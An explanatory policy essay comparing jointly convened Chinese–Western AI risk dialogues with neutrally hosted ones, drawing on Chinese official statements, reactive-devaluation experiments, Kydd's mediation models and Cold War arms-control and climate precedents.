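# Joint Chinese–Western convening of AI risk dialogues compared with neutral hosting

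## What is the choice between co-convening and neutral hosting, and what suspicion must it answer?

Chinese and Western scientists, former officials and governments have been meeting for several years to discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. These include AI systems that might escape human control, criminals who might use AI to build weapons or break into networks, and military accidents. In some cases, a Chinese and a Western figure jointly convene the talks and set the agenda. In others, both sides leave this to an outsider, such as Singapore or a United Nations body. The choice matters because many people in China suspect that Western talk of AI safety is a way of holding China back, and the two arrangements give them different grounds for doubt.

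Suppose a Chinese and a Western chair jointly propose a limit on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI models. A wary official in Beijing would notice that a Chinese scientist could have struck the item out and did not. The official might still wonder whether that scientist has spent too long among Western colleagues, or was merely asked to sign a draft written in California. If Singapore proposed the same limit instead, there would be no American name on it, and attending would concede nothing to Washington. But there would be no Chinese name on it either, and the official would want to know who had advised the host. In both cases, the official would still need to know which country the limit would slow down, which has little to do with who chairs the dialogue.

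### Who holds the agenda

In co-convening, Chinese and Western figures or institutions jointly call a dialogue and share control of its agenda. The best-known case is the series of dialogues convened by the computer scientists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. In neutral hosting, a party from neither side calls the dialogue and controls its agenda. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first session in July 2026, and safety was one of four themes. The World AI Cooperation Organization fits neither definition because China, one of the two sides, proposed it and now hosts it in Shanghai.

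Agenda control means power over the topics, the invitation list, the drafting of the text, and the staff work between meetings. Whoever picks the topics decides whether the training limit comes up at all. The invitation list determines whether engineers who carry out large training runs attend, or only people who worry about them. The drafter chooses between "must limit" and "should consider limiting". The secretariat, the staff who prepare, run and follow up a dialogue, can keep the item alive for the next meeting or let it drop. A dialogue may name a chair from each side while one side's staff do all of this work, so co-convening comes in degrees. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) dates the AI partnership between Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington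 to October 2019. The partnership has the outward form of co-convening, but an outsider cannot tell from the two institutions' names who drafts.

Where a meeting is held is a separate question from who convenes it. Geneva has hosted both kinds of meeting. The American and Chinese governments held their own AI talks there in May 2024, and the UN dialogue opened there two years later. Co-conveners can meet on neutral ground and still control the meeting. The venue affects control mainly when a government can refuse visas and so change who attends, and funding affects it when the funder picks the staff.

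Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track II talks involve only private experts. Talks on one track can continue while those on another stop. After the 2024 meeting, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years, until their presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter on Chinese AI safety. Track II talks continued during that time. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026), a Tsinghua scholar who has watched these talks, lists loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and terminology among their topics.

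The output also differs by track. Private experts typically produce a consensus statement, which participants sign in their own names. Governments at the UN can co-sponsor a draft resolution by formally adding their state's name to it, which shows stronger support than voting for it.

### What Chinese texts object to

The containment suspicion is the belief, held by some people in China, that Western AI safety proposals aim to slow China's development or would have that effect. It grew out of US restrictions on computer chips. During his first term, President Trump put the telecoms firm Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms to which American companies need a licence to export. The Biden administration went much further on 7 October 2022, when it introduced new export controls. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how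 these controls blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China.

In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes what followed. In 2024 the controls expanded to cover high-bandwidth memory, more chip-making equipment and software tools. In her reading, the target had shifted from particular firms to "the entire process by which China's frontier AI capability is generated". By 2025 Washington was also promoting a full American package of hardware, models and standards to its allies.

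Beijing's official replies to U.S. export controls have hardly changed in four years. On 14 October 2022, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching of the national security concept" to hobble Chinese firms. The Commerce Ministry made the same complaint about the December 2024 controls and added "economic coercion", according to iChongqing's *China Firmly Opposes U.S. Semiconductor Export Control Measures* (2024). The ministry repeated the "overstretch" charge in its *Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities to its "Entity List"*, after new listings in October 2025.

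President Xi Jinping announced China's main statement on AI governance during this dispute, at a forum in Beijing on 17 and 18 October 2023. Washington tightened its chip rules on the 17th, according to Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023). The timing is probably a coincidence, since officials must have drafted the statement earlier, but the text clearly reflects the chip dispute. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), Beijing opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures". Beijing also calls for testing based on levels of risk, AI that always remains under human control, and an international institution within the UN framework.

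By July 2026, Xi had included the complaint about chips in his own remarks on safety. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he asked for monitoring and emergency response to keep AI under human control. In the next sentence, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI".

These official statements attack export controls and exclusive blocs, but none calls AI safety itself a cover. The blunter accusations come from commentators and state media, and they intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Guo Jiakun, speaking for the Foreign Ministry, responded by warning against "fear-mongering", as reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).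 A column in Jewish World Review reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article for the state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua described the matter as ordinary competition, saying that a leader who finds it hard to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down".

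The suspicion has some basis. As Qi points out, Amodei used the same letter to call for restraint and to urge tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese labs that allegedly train their models on the output of American ones.

### Motive and effect

The suspicion combines a claim about motive with a claim about effect, and a dialogue can do much more about one than the other. The claim about motive is that Americans, or people who serve American interests, are behind the agenda. The claim about effect concerns whom the rules would bind, whatever anyone intended.

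In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) raises concerns about both who writes the rules and what effect they have, but she does so carefully because she wants cooperation. She writes that China will not let itself be "folded passively into" frameworks that the United States alone defines, and that governance can't work if "one side writes the standards" while the other submits to inspection. She also warns that guardrails must not create "new technology barriers", and that safety evaluation must not become a pretext for intrusive audits of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training data. She would accept common evaluation formats, shared risk terms and exchanges on testing methods.

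How a dialogue is convened bears directly on the complaint about authorship. If a Chinese co-chair chose the topics and drafted the text, then "the Americans wrote this" is false, and Chinese colleagues can check. A neutral host can also make that claim false, but it does less to address Cai's word "passively", because China may still have had no part in writing a framework from Singapore or Geneva.

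The complaint about effect is different, since a fair chair can still produce a rule that favors one side. According to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI, reported by Tanner and colleagues, about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and about 15% is in China. A rule that froze both countries at their present totals would preserve an American lead of five to one. A single ceiling on the size of any training run would probably constrain American companies first. A rule enforced by withholding chips from violators would mostly affect China, because China is the buyer. All three are "limits on large training runs", and a Chinese official could reasonably welcome one and reject the others. Who convenes the talks matters here only to the extent that it changes which version ends up in the text.

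No convening design seems likely to satisfy people who hold the motive claim in its strongest form. The experts in Qi's article treat both Amodei's call to slow down and American officials' refusal to do so as containment. Someone who sees the same motive in both can also take a Chinese co-chair's signature as proof that the co-chair was naive. Some readers in Beijing presumably reason this way. The readers worth designing for are those who, like Cai, say what would satisfy them.

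Chinese texts do not consistently favour either design. Cai's demand for reciprocity points towards shared ownership, but she also says that governance cannot become a closed club of technological powers, and the 2023 Initiative supports a UN institution. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a well-regarded foreign policy think tank, leans towards co-convening. In Concordia AI's summary, it argues that only China and the United States have the resources and convening power to bring the rest of the world to an effective framework.

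### Chinese concern about catastrophic risk

The Chinese side also has people who worry about AI itself, not only about the West. The same essay warns that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, spoke that July about losing control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a Chinese standards committee telling companies to be cautious with any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also quotes Peking University computer scientists who expect an "intelligence explosion" to end in catastrophe by default. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the experts whom China's new AI safety body elevated appear genuinely concerned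 about catastrophic risk.

People who worry about the dangers of AI are often also suspicious of joint efforts to address them. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries stay at odds and turn advanced AI on each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She also writes that American efforts to block China's technology have damaged the atmosphere for cooperation. Someone like Fu already believes that AI is dangerous, but she would need some assurance that a joint remedy is really joint.

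It is hard to judge how far such people speak for the state. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, so their collection can't show how common the view is. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), written for an American think tank, Lee grants that the government's latest safety framework recognises loss-of-control risk, but thinks the community behind such language has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Lee's best evidence is an essay by the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin. It begins with hostile forces using fake video to stir up unrest, and it proposes stronger Party leadership as the remedy, without slowing development.

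### How to tell whether suspicion has fallen

Nobody can observe a ministry's suspicion directly, so the comparison has to measure conduct. The uptake scale has four steps, from lowest to highest: a party attends a dialogue, signs the text, repeats the content in its own official documents, and acts on the content to its own disadvantage, for instance by delaying a model or opening a laboratory to inspectors. China took the first two steps in 2023, when it attended the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed the declaration.

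The third step requires checking dates, because repetition counts as uptake only where the content was new to the party that repeats it. The Initiative had already insisted on human control of AI in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit met, so the same language in a later Chinese document does not count as uptake from the summit.

The scale's main weakness is selection. People who attend were already willing or had permission to come, and in China permission can matter as much as willingness. A Chinese scientist who signs a strong statement may already have held that opinion for ten years. The bias also differs between the designs. Co-convenors tend to invite people they can work with, so signatures come easily. The UN dialogue seats all 193 member states, so China's attendance there is almost no evidence of trust. A count of attendances and signatures would therefore reflect who was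 invited more than how well each design works. Better evidence would come from people who did not attend, such as an industrial ministry that adopts a dialogue's wording after years of ignoring the subject.

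## Why should it matter who puts an agenda forward?

People often think less of a proposal once they learn that a rival made it, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the best-known demonstration, from the last years of the Cold War, Stillinger, Ross and colleagues at Stanford asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The plan was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some people that it came from President Reagan, others that it came from neutral policy analysts, and others that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

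By the figures usually quoted, about 90% of people saw the plan as even-handed or good for the United States when they thought it came from Reagan, compared with about 80% when they thought it came from the analysts and 44% from Gorbachev. These percentages come from the team's unpublished manuscript, so they are best taken as approximate. Ross returned to the subject in a 1995 book chapter, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*.

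The plan lost 46 points when it carried a rival's name, but only about 10 when it simply lacked a friendly one. If Chinese officials reacted the same way, having almost anyone else propose an idea would avoid most of the damage done by an American label, which would favor neutral hosts. But the Americans in the study had no particular reason to distrust the analysts, while Chinese officials may well have reasons to be wary of Singapore or Geneva.

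*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports similar tests with people living through the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians rather than to Israel's government. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the "other side".

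In the second study, Jewish hawks thought that a proposal credited to the dovish Israeli government of the day was relatively bad for their own people and good for the adversary, but Jewish doves did not. So a proposal from one's own government can also lose support among people who already suspect that government of being soft. This matters a good deal for co-convening, because a hard-liner in Beijing could feel the same way about a Chinese scientist.

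*Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, points out that distrusting a proposal because an enemy supports it is "not necessarily irrational". Someone who can't tell what a proposal is worth can reasonably treat that support as a bad sign. Few officials can work out for themselves what a cap on training runs would do to their country's industry in five years, so they have good reason to consider who is asking for it.

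### Proposals with two authors

Every plan in these two sets of experiments was attributed to one person or group, so nobody rated a plan that Reagan and Gorbachev had put forward together. The closest tests of joint authorship come from party politics, where researchers can credit a policy to politicians from both sides.

The largest of these was an experiment on pandemic policy in August 2020, with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022, *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*) showed each person one of two policies, emphasising either public health or economic recovery, and randomly attributed it to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts that included the World Health Organization. People then rated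 their support from −3 to +3.

| Who proposed the policy | Average support |
|---|---|
| The other side's politicians | 0.66 |
| A coalition of both sides | 0.93 |
| Nonpartisan experts | 0.99 |
| One's own side's politicians | 1.00 |

Support for the coalition's policies was statistically indistinguishable from support for policies from people's own side. Including rival politicians did not measurably reduce support, as long as politicians from people's own side were included too. Support for the experts' policies was about as high. A follow-up on sharing vaccines between countries, with 2,463 of the American respondents, gave similar results.

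An earlier pair of experiments, *Party over pandemic*, found much the same in April 2020. Among 1,802 Americans, policies from experts and bipartisan groups won wider support than policies from people's own leaders. The British experiment, with 1,825 people, did not test policies from bipartisan groups.

The results therefore favour both designs over a proposal from the rival alone, but give little reason to prefer one design to the other. Authorship also seems to have a modest effect. The gap between a rival's policy and one's own side's policy was about a third of a point. The gap between the two policies was more than twice as large, as people preferred the one that emphasised public health whoever proposed it. This fits the distinction between motive and effect in the case of AI, where a change of convener can help but the content of the rule probably matters more.

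These experiments are only indirect evidence of how a Chinese ministry would react. The respondents were ordinary citizens judging politicians in their own country, and none of the seven countries was China. They saw only a label and had no reason to ask who had written the draft. The neutral party also had an advantage that a neutral government hosting an AI dialogue may lack, because people had good reason to think that epidemiologists knew about epidemics. Flores and colleagues found that, on the same scale of −3 to +3, people rated their trust in and warmth towards experts at 1.15, compared with 0.65 for their own politicians.

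### Why advice from a partisan can be easier to believe

The surveys measure how people react to a proposer's name, but they don't explain why a careful official should pay attention to it. A game theory model in *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) offers an explanation, which goes against the common view that a mediator should have no stake in the outcome. In the model, two states are in a dispute over something they can divide. One state, the holder, is content with the present division but can't tell whether the other, the challenger, is willing to fight for more.

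A mediator has some information about the challenger's resolve, though it may be wrong. She speaks to the holder, who then makes an offer. If the challenger rejects it, the two sides fight.

Her advice is what economists call cheap talk, because she loses nothing by giving it. A costly signal, such as mobilising an army, has a downside for the sender. Mobilising raises the risk of war, so a state that is unwilling to fight has a reason to avoid it. Cheap talk doesn't discourage bluffing in this way, so the listener has to ask whether the speaker has an incentive to lie.

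A mediator who only wants to prevent war has a strong incentive to warn the holder that the challenger will fight. If the holder believes this, it offers more, and a larger offer makes war less likely even when the challenger is probably bluffing. The mediator therefore gives the same warning whatever she has learned. The holder can work this out, so it ignores the warning.

Kydd's illustrative values show how strong the temptation to lie is. The holder has 0.6 of a prize worth 1 and would win a war with probability 0.4. The mediator's information is wrong 40% of the time, and a war would do 0.3 worth of damage to her and the same to the holder. Suppose her information suggests that the challenger will back down. In Kydd's formulas, if she reports this honestly, the holder offers the challenger 0.50 and the chance of war is 20%. If she lies, the offer rises to about 0.58 and the chance of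 war falls to about 3%, so a mediator who doesn't care how the prize is divided will lie.

A mediator who wants the holder to keep a larger share loses by lying, because the holder then gives up more than necessary. With these values, she tells the truth if she cares about the holder's share between roughly 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as the holder does. Below that range, she fears war more than she values the prize. Above it, she is so partisan that she would hide a danger of war to avoid a concession. Within it, the holder can believe her when she recommends a concession, because she would have said if it were unnecessary.

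Kydd illustrates the point with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to withdraw even if it were false. In 1999 Russia warned Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, of a ground invasion, and its envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, persuaded him to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Kydd argues that Chernomyrdin succeeded because Russia was on Serbia's side. He notes that another scholar doubts both that Russia was still on Serbia's side and that the threat of invasion mattered.

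In an AI dialogue, the concession would be something like a limit on training runs. A Chinese co-convener might be well known for wanting Chinese laboratories to succeed. If she tells Beijing that the limit is worth accepting, her advice carries weight because she would have preferred to advise against it. A host who mainly wants a signed declaration would recommend the limit whether or not it was worth accepting.

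Kydd's model is narrower than this comparison suggests. It covers only information about whether the other side will fight, and its mediator doesn't write the proposal or choose the topics. Kydd says that real mediators do both. His result therefore bears on whose advice an official should believe, and only indirectly on who should control an agenda.

Kydd also explains why good mediators are hard to find. A useful mediator favours the listener but knows something about the other side. People usually gain that knowledge through long contact, which tends to make them sympathetic to the other side. Haig understood the British because he had worked with them for years, but this also made him useless to Argentina as a mediator. A Chinese scientist who can speak with authority about American laboratories is likely to have the same problem.

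A mediator may also become believable in other ways. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, start from Kydd's result and argue that mediators from democracies risk more by deceiving, because a free press is more likely to expose them. On that view, a neutral host can be credible if others can catch it lying.

### When each side fears that the other will cheat

Kydd's first model fits a crisis in which one country doubts the other's resolve. The containment suspicion looks more like a problem of trust. Beijing worries that if China held back, the United States would take advantage. Kydd developed a second model for such problems in a working paper, *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), and published it the following year.

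Two parties each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. A party that cheats while the other cooperates gets a payoff that only it knows, and the victim takes a loss. A party is trustworthy if it would get no more from cheating than from mutual cooperation.

Even trustworthy parties may both refuse to cooperate if each doubts that the other will. Suppose a country prefers honest cooperation to anything else, but would gain 0.8 by cheating and lose 0.2 if the other side cheated. It should cooperate only if it thinks the other side is at least 50% likely to do so.

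A mediator who knows something about each party's past behaviour can help by privately vouching for each to the other. The difficulty is again whether she would ever give a bad report. A mediator who only wants an agreement will vouch for everyone. One who favours the United States will tell China that the Americans are reliable whether or not they are, because she does not mind if they cheat. In a single encounter, only a mediator who would rather see no deal than see either side exploited can be honest with both. Kydd calls such a mediator exploitation averse.

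In both models, a mediator who cares only about avoiding conflict has no influence. The models differ on bias. In the 2003 model, the mediator has to favour the party she is advising. In the later one, she cannot reassure both parties if she favours either. Kydd attributes the difference to the earlier model's omission of mediators who want a moderate outcome. Kydd (2006), the published version, requires that in a single encounter the mediator care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome, and not be too averse to conflict.

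In both models, then, a government that says it has no view on AI and only wants the great powers to talk is the wrong kind of neutral host. Kydd makes a similar point about George Mitchell, the American senator who mediated in Northern Ireland and assured the parties that his only interest was to help them. If that had been literally true, he would have been poor at building trust. A small country that would suffer if either Washington or Beijing cheated on a safety agreement would be a better host, as long as both governments believed it would suffer.

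Repeated meetings make the requirements less strict. If the parties drop any mediator who vouches for someone who then cheats, a mediator who values future work has a reason to be honest even if she is somewhat biased. This incentive fails if she gains more from cheating by the side she favours than from a successful agreement, because she is then most eager to vouch for that side when it is least trustworthy. Kydd suggests that UN mediators and countries that specialise in peacemaking, such as the Scandinavian countries, could have reputations worth protecting. By the same reasoning, a host that organises only one summit has much less to lose.

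Kydd's later model also has a result that helps the case for co-convening. A mediator biased towards one party can still be honest with that party about the other, because she doesn't want her own side to be cheated. A Chinese co-convener could therefore give Beijing a believable report on the Americans, and an American or Canadian one could do the same for Washington about the Chinese. Neither could reassure both governments alone. This is a plausible extension of Kydd's argument, but he hasn't proved it, because he doesn't model two mediators who work together and might strike bargains between themselves.

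A mediator also needs to know something that the parties don't. Kydd points out in the 2003 paper that a go-between who only passes on what each government says doesn't help, because governments will bluff to her as readily as to each other. A co-convener who has argued over the draft line by line has learned something about the other side's intentions. A neutral host with a capable staff also learns something about them, but a host that only provides the room does not.

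### Insiders who have to live with the result

*Mediating Conflict in Central America* (Wehr and Lederach, 1991) reaches a similar view of partial mediators from a very different starting point. It studies the Esquipulas peace process of the 1980s, particularly the dispute between Nicaragua's Sandinista government and Indian leaders on the Atlantic coast, and contrasts two kinds of mediator. The "outsider-neutral" has authority because she has no connection to the parties. The "insider-partial" comes from within the conflict and has authority because of *confianza*, a trust that rests on personal ties.

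These ties exist before the mediation and continue after it. Wehr and Lederach, whom Kydd quotes, write that such mediators "do not leave the postnegotiation situation". Kydd reads this as an example of his repeated game. People who will deal with the mediator again can punish her if she misleads them, so a moderately partial mediator with these ties may be a safer choice than an impartial outsider.

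If an agenda that a Chinese co-convener helped write turned out to be a trap, she would have to answer to her colleagues and the officials who had listened to her. A neutral host's staff would be embarrassed, but most of them would not have to answer to anyone in Beijing.

The comparison is limited because *confianza* in Nicaragua grew out of personal relationships between the mediator and the people in dispute, and a computer scientist may have no such relationship with the ministries that regulate AI or buy chips. *Insider Mediation in Peace Processes* (Roepstorff and Bernhard, 2013) notes that it is often unclear who counts as an insider. People in California would see a professor in Beijing as an insider, but an official at the Ministry of State Security might see the same professor as an outsider for spending several weeks a year with foreign AI researchers. This example is hypothetical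 and doesn't show how the Chinese state regards the actual co-conveners.

Wehr and Lederach recommend teams that include both insiders and outsider-neutrals. In the Nicaraguan case, the insiders were effective in combination with outsider-neutrals, who brought objectivity. In AI dialogues, a mixed team would mean Chinese and Western co-owners with some help from outsiders, who would not control the agenda.

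### How much a name should change an official's mind

A calculation with invented numbers helps bring these arguments together. A Chinese official thinks there is a 60% chance that a proposed AI safety agenda has a containment motive. She then learns that a respected Chinese scientist has agreed to co-own it. She believes there is a 90% chance he would join a benign agenda. For a containment agenda she puts the chance at 30%, since he might misjudge it or feel pressured to join.

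If 60 of 100 such agendas aim at containment and 40 are benign, the scientist would join 18 of the 60 and 36 of the 40. Of the 54 agendas he joins, 18 aim at containment, so the official's suspicion should fall from 60% to 33%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence.

A neutral host's support is weaker evidence to her that an agenda is benign. She expects the host to back a benign agenda with the same probability, 0.9, but a containment agenda with probability 0.7, because it might not notice the motive or might not mind. The table adds a third case, a Chinese co-owner whom the official considers too friendly to the West.

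| Who is asked to lend a name | Chance of accepting a benign agenda | Chance of accepting a containment agenda | Suspicion if they accept | Suspicion if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese co-owner seen as independent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 33% | 91% |
| Neutral host | 0.9 | 0.7 | 54% | 82% |
| Chinese co-owner seen as too friendly to the West | 0.9 | 0.8 | 57% | 75% |

The friendly co-owner does slightly worse than the neutral host, even though he is Chinese. The effect of a person's support depends on how much less likely the official thinks that person is to accept a bad agenda than a good one. Nationality matters only if it changes that belief. The advantage of co-convening therefore depends on how independent the co-owner seems. If the official thinks he would sign anything, suspicion stays at 60%.

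The independent scientist's decision to join is a costly signal. He is unlikely to join a containment agenda because doing so could ruin his standing at home, and the official knows this. If joining carried no such risk, she would have less reason to set the figure as low as 0.3. She would also raise it if she learned that he had a title but no say over the topics or the draft, since he might then have joined without knowing what the agenda would contain.

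The last column shows that suspicion rises to 91% if the independent scientist is known to have refused, higher than after a refusal by either of the others. Advocates of co-convening seldom mention this risk. Organisers who approach such a person publicly could end up under more suspicion, so they may be tempted to approach someone more agreeable, whose acceptance will do little to reduce it.

An official who starts out almost certain will remain suspicious in all of these cases. If she starts at 95%, the independent co-owner's acceptance lowers her estimate only to 86%. The calculation concerns only motive, so even an official who is fully reassured about motive may object to the rule's effect.

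## How did shared chairs and neutral hosts fare between earlier rivals?

Experiments and models can only suggest how a shared agenda might work, but American, Soviet and later Chinese experts tried several arrangements during the Cold War. In one, the Chinese side started with a suspicion much like today's.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed nuclear tests only underground. Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's bomb project, for a report on the treaty. According to *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019), Zhu titled the report "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". He reasoned that the two superpowers had already done almost all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground. China had not yet exploded a bomb and needed to begin in the atmosphere, so Zhu concluded that the treaty's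 main purpose was to stop China.

He was right about whom the treaty favoured and largely right about the motive, since President Kennedy hoped the ban would keep China from becoming a nuclear power. China stayed out of the treaty and tested its first bomb the next year. But in 1996, after Zhu had spent several years overseeing talks with American scientists, China signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

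### Private talks between weapons scientists

The US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee in 1980 to hold private arms-control talks with Soviet scientists. In May 1988 its chairman, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, proposed similar talks in Beijing. He explained that under the terms used with Moscow, the Americans would keep their government informed and the two sides would issue no joint statements or public reports. The two sides therefore had no joint text to argue over.

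Panofsky met about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts, several of whom had helped to build the bomb. The only other American was a student who took notes. Panofsky's years of advising China on building a particle collider helped. The first question after his introduction was about his committee's budget, which he said came from private foundations and accumulated funds. One Chinese speaker worried that if his own side took government money, "we will not be speaking as independent scientists". Panofsky replied that he knew the two sides differed but that the talks would still be useful.

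Zhu sought clearance from the Central Military Commission before the formal talks opened that October. Hu Side, a weapons scientist who took part, later recalled that the delegation reported to Zhu every night, and that Zhu suggested what to ask and which opinions to express. The State Department briefed the Americans before they left, but Wang does not describe them receiving similar guidance each night.

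This made the Chinese scientists poor guides to what independent Chinese experts thought, but it may have helped to reassure Beijing. In the earlier calculation, a Chinese co-owner did little to reduce an official's suspicion if the official considered the co-owner too friendly to the West. Few officials could have thought that of the man who had called the test ban a scam.

Control of the agenda became more equal over time. At the October meeting, the American weapons designer Michael May opened with a paper on arms control in space, and two Chinese scientists responded with their own papers. By 1991 China had a standing counterpart to the American committee, chaired by Zhu, with a defence commission as its first sponsor. Zhu declined to seek money from foreign foundations. He also recruited staff and started training students in the field, so the Chinese side could bring its own analysis.

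China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, giving up its claim to a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Panofsky thought the talks had probably helped. But He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had argued with him about such explosions, said he had changed his mind because of the pollution they would cause. Although he could argue freely in the talks, he still suspected that Panofsky opposed reprocessing nuclear fuel partly to protect the market for American fuel. Wang grants that the talks' influence is hard to judge because Chinese archives are closed.

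On the uptake scale, signing the test ban counts as making a sacrifice, though Chinese weapons scientists had worked to reduce that sacrifice. When Washington proposed a comprehensive ban in 1992, Zhu and others persuaded their government to speed up its testing. China announced a moratorium on 29 July 1996, hours after its last explosion.

Political crises interrupted this cooperation but did not end it. The academy's talks lapsed after the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989 and resumed in California in October 1991. A related programme between the two countries' nuclear laboratories ended in 1999, amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets. The academy's talks continued, and the National Academies now list cyber security and crisis management among the talks' topics.

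### Climate limits as a cap on development

Wang says Chinese scientists did much the same on climate change, studying the problem and then persuading their government to act. The formal arrangement was very different. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN agencies founded in 1988 to assess research, combines a neutral host with shared chairs. Each of its working groups has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, a rule that the UN's scientific panel on AI also follows.

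Chinese scientists have co-chaired the IPCC's Working Group I, which assesses the physical science of climate change, since it prepared its 2001 report. Ding Yihui co-chaired that report with John Houghton of Britain. Qin Dahe co-chaired the next two, first with Susan Solomon of the United States and then with Thomas Stocker of Switzerland. For all three reports, the group's main support staff worked in the Western co-chair's country. But governments approve the summaries line by line, so China's government could object to the wording regardless of who drafted it.

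China's government feared that emission limits would cap the country's development before it became rich. In 2009 Ding Zhongli, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and several colleagues examined the main proposals for sharing emission cuts, including one from the climate panel's work. They calculated that these proposals would leave rich countries with much higher emissions per person than poor ones. In a television interview the next year, Ding asked whether Chinese people counted as people.

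By then Chinese scientists had co-chaired Working Group I, which produced the findings on warming, for about a decade. But Ding's main complaint was about who should cut emissions. China considered the panel's work on that unfair, and the figures came from Working Group III, whose co-chairs at the time were from the Netherlands and Sierra Leone.

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, China offered to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output but refused any limit on the total. It first gave a date for its emissions to peak, around 2030, in a joint announcement with the United States in November 2014. Qin was co-chair throughout those years, so the pairing can't explain the change. Domestic interests look like the better explanation, because in the meantime smog had become a political problem in Chinese cities and China had come to dominate the manufacture of solar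 panels.

The pairing may have had a smaller effect. Chinese official documents accepted the panel's finding that people were warming the climate, and a Chinese co-chair presumably made that finding easier to cite. But China has many climate scientists and might have accepted the finding anyway.

### Joint ownership between Washington and Moscow

The Dartmouth Conferences, named after the American college where they began in 1960, brought together prominent Americans and Soviets who held no formal negotiating role. Two Moscow research institutes, one on the world economy and one on the United States and Canada, were the main organisers on the Soviet side, according to *Dartmouth Dialogue*. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the Record* describes the 1984 meeting, which the Kettering Foundation in Ohio administered. Co-chairs led 18 Americans and 12 Soviets in private discussions of political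 relations, arms control, trade and regional conflicts, and the participants issued no public statement.

In Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992*, Saunders, an American participant, explained where some of these topics came from. In 1981 a full meeting discussed why détente, the earlier easing of tension, had failed. The answers fell into two groups, arms control and regional conflicts, and the conference set up a task force for each. The regional group kept a continuing agenda that included Afghanistan, southern Africa and the Middle East. The two sides therefore diagnosed the failure together before they chose the topics, and the task forces kept those topics active between meetings.

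The evidence for Dartmouth's influence comes largely from people who were there. George Sherry, interviewed by Spencer (1992) in *George Sherry (Dartmouth Group), 1992*, said Dartmouth had a "tremendous effect" because members of Mikhail Gorbachev's team had attended. But Moscow may have sent people who were already open to reform, in which case their later policies are weak evidence of the conferences' influence.

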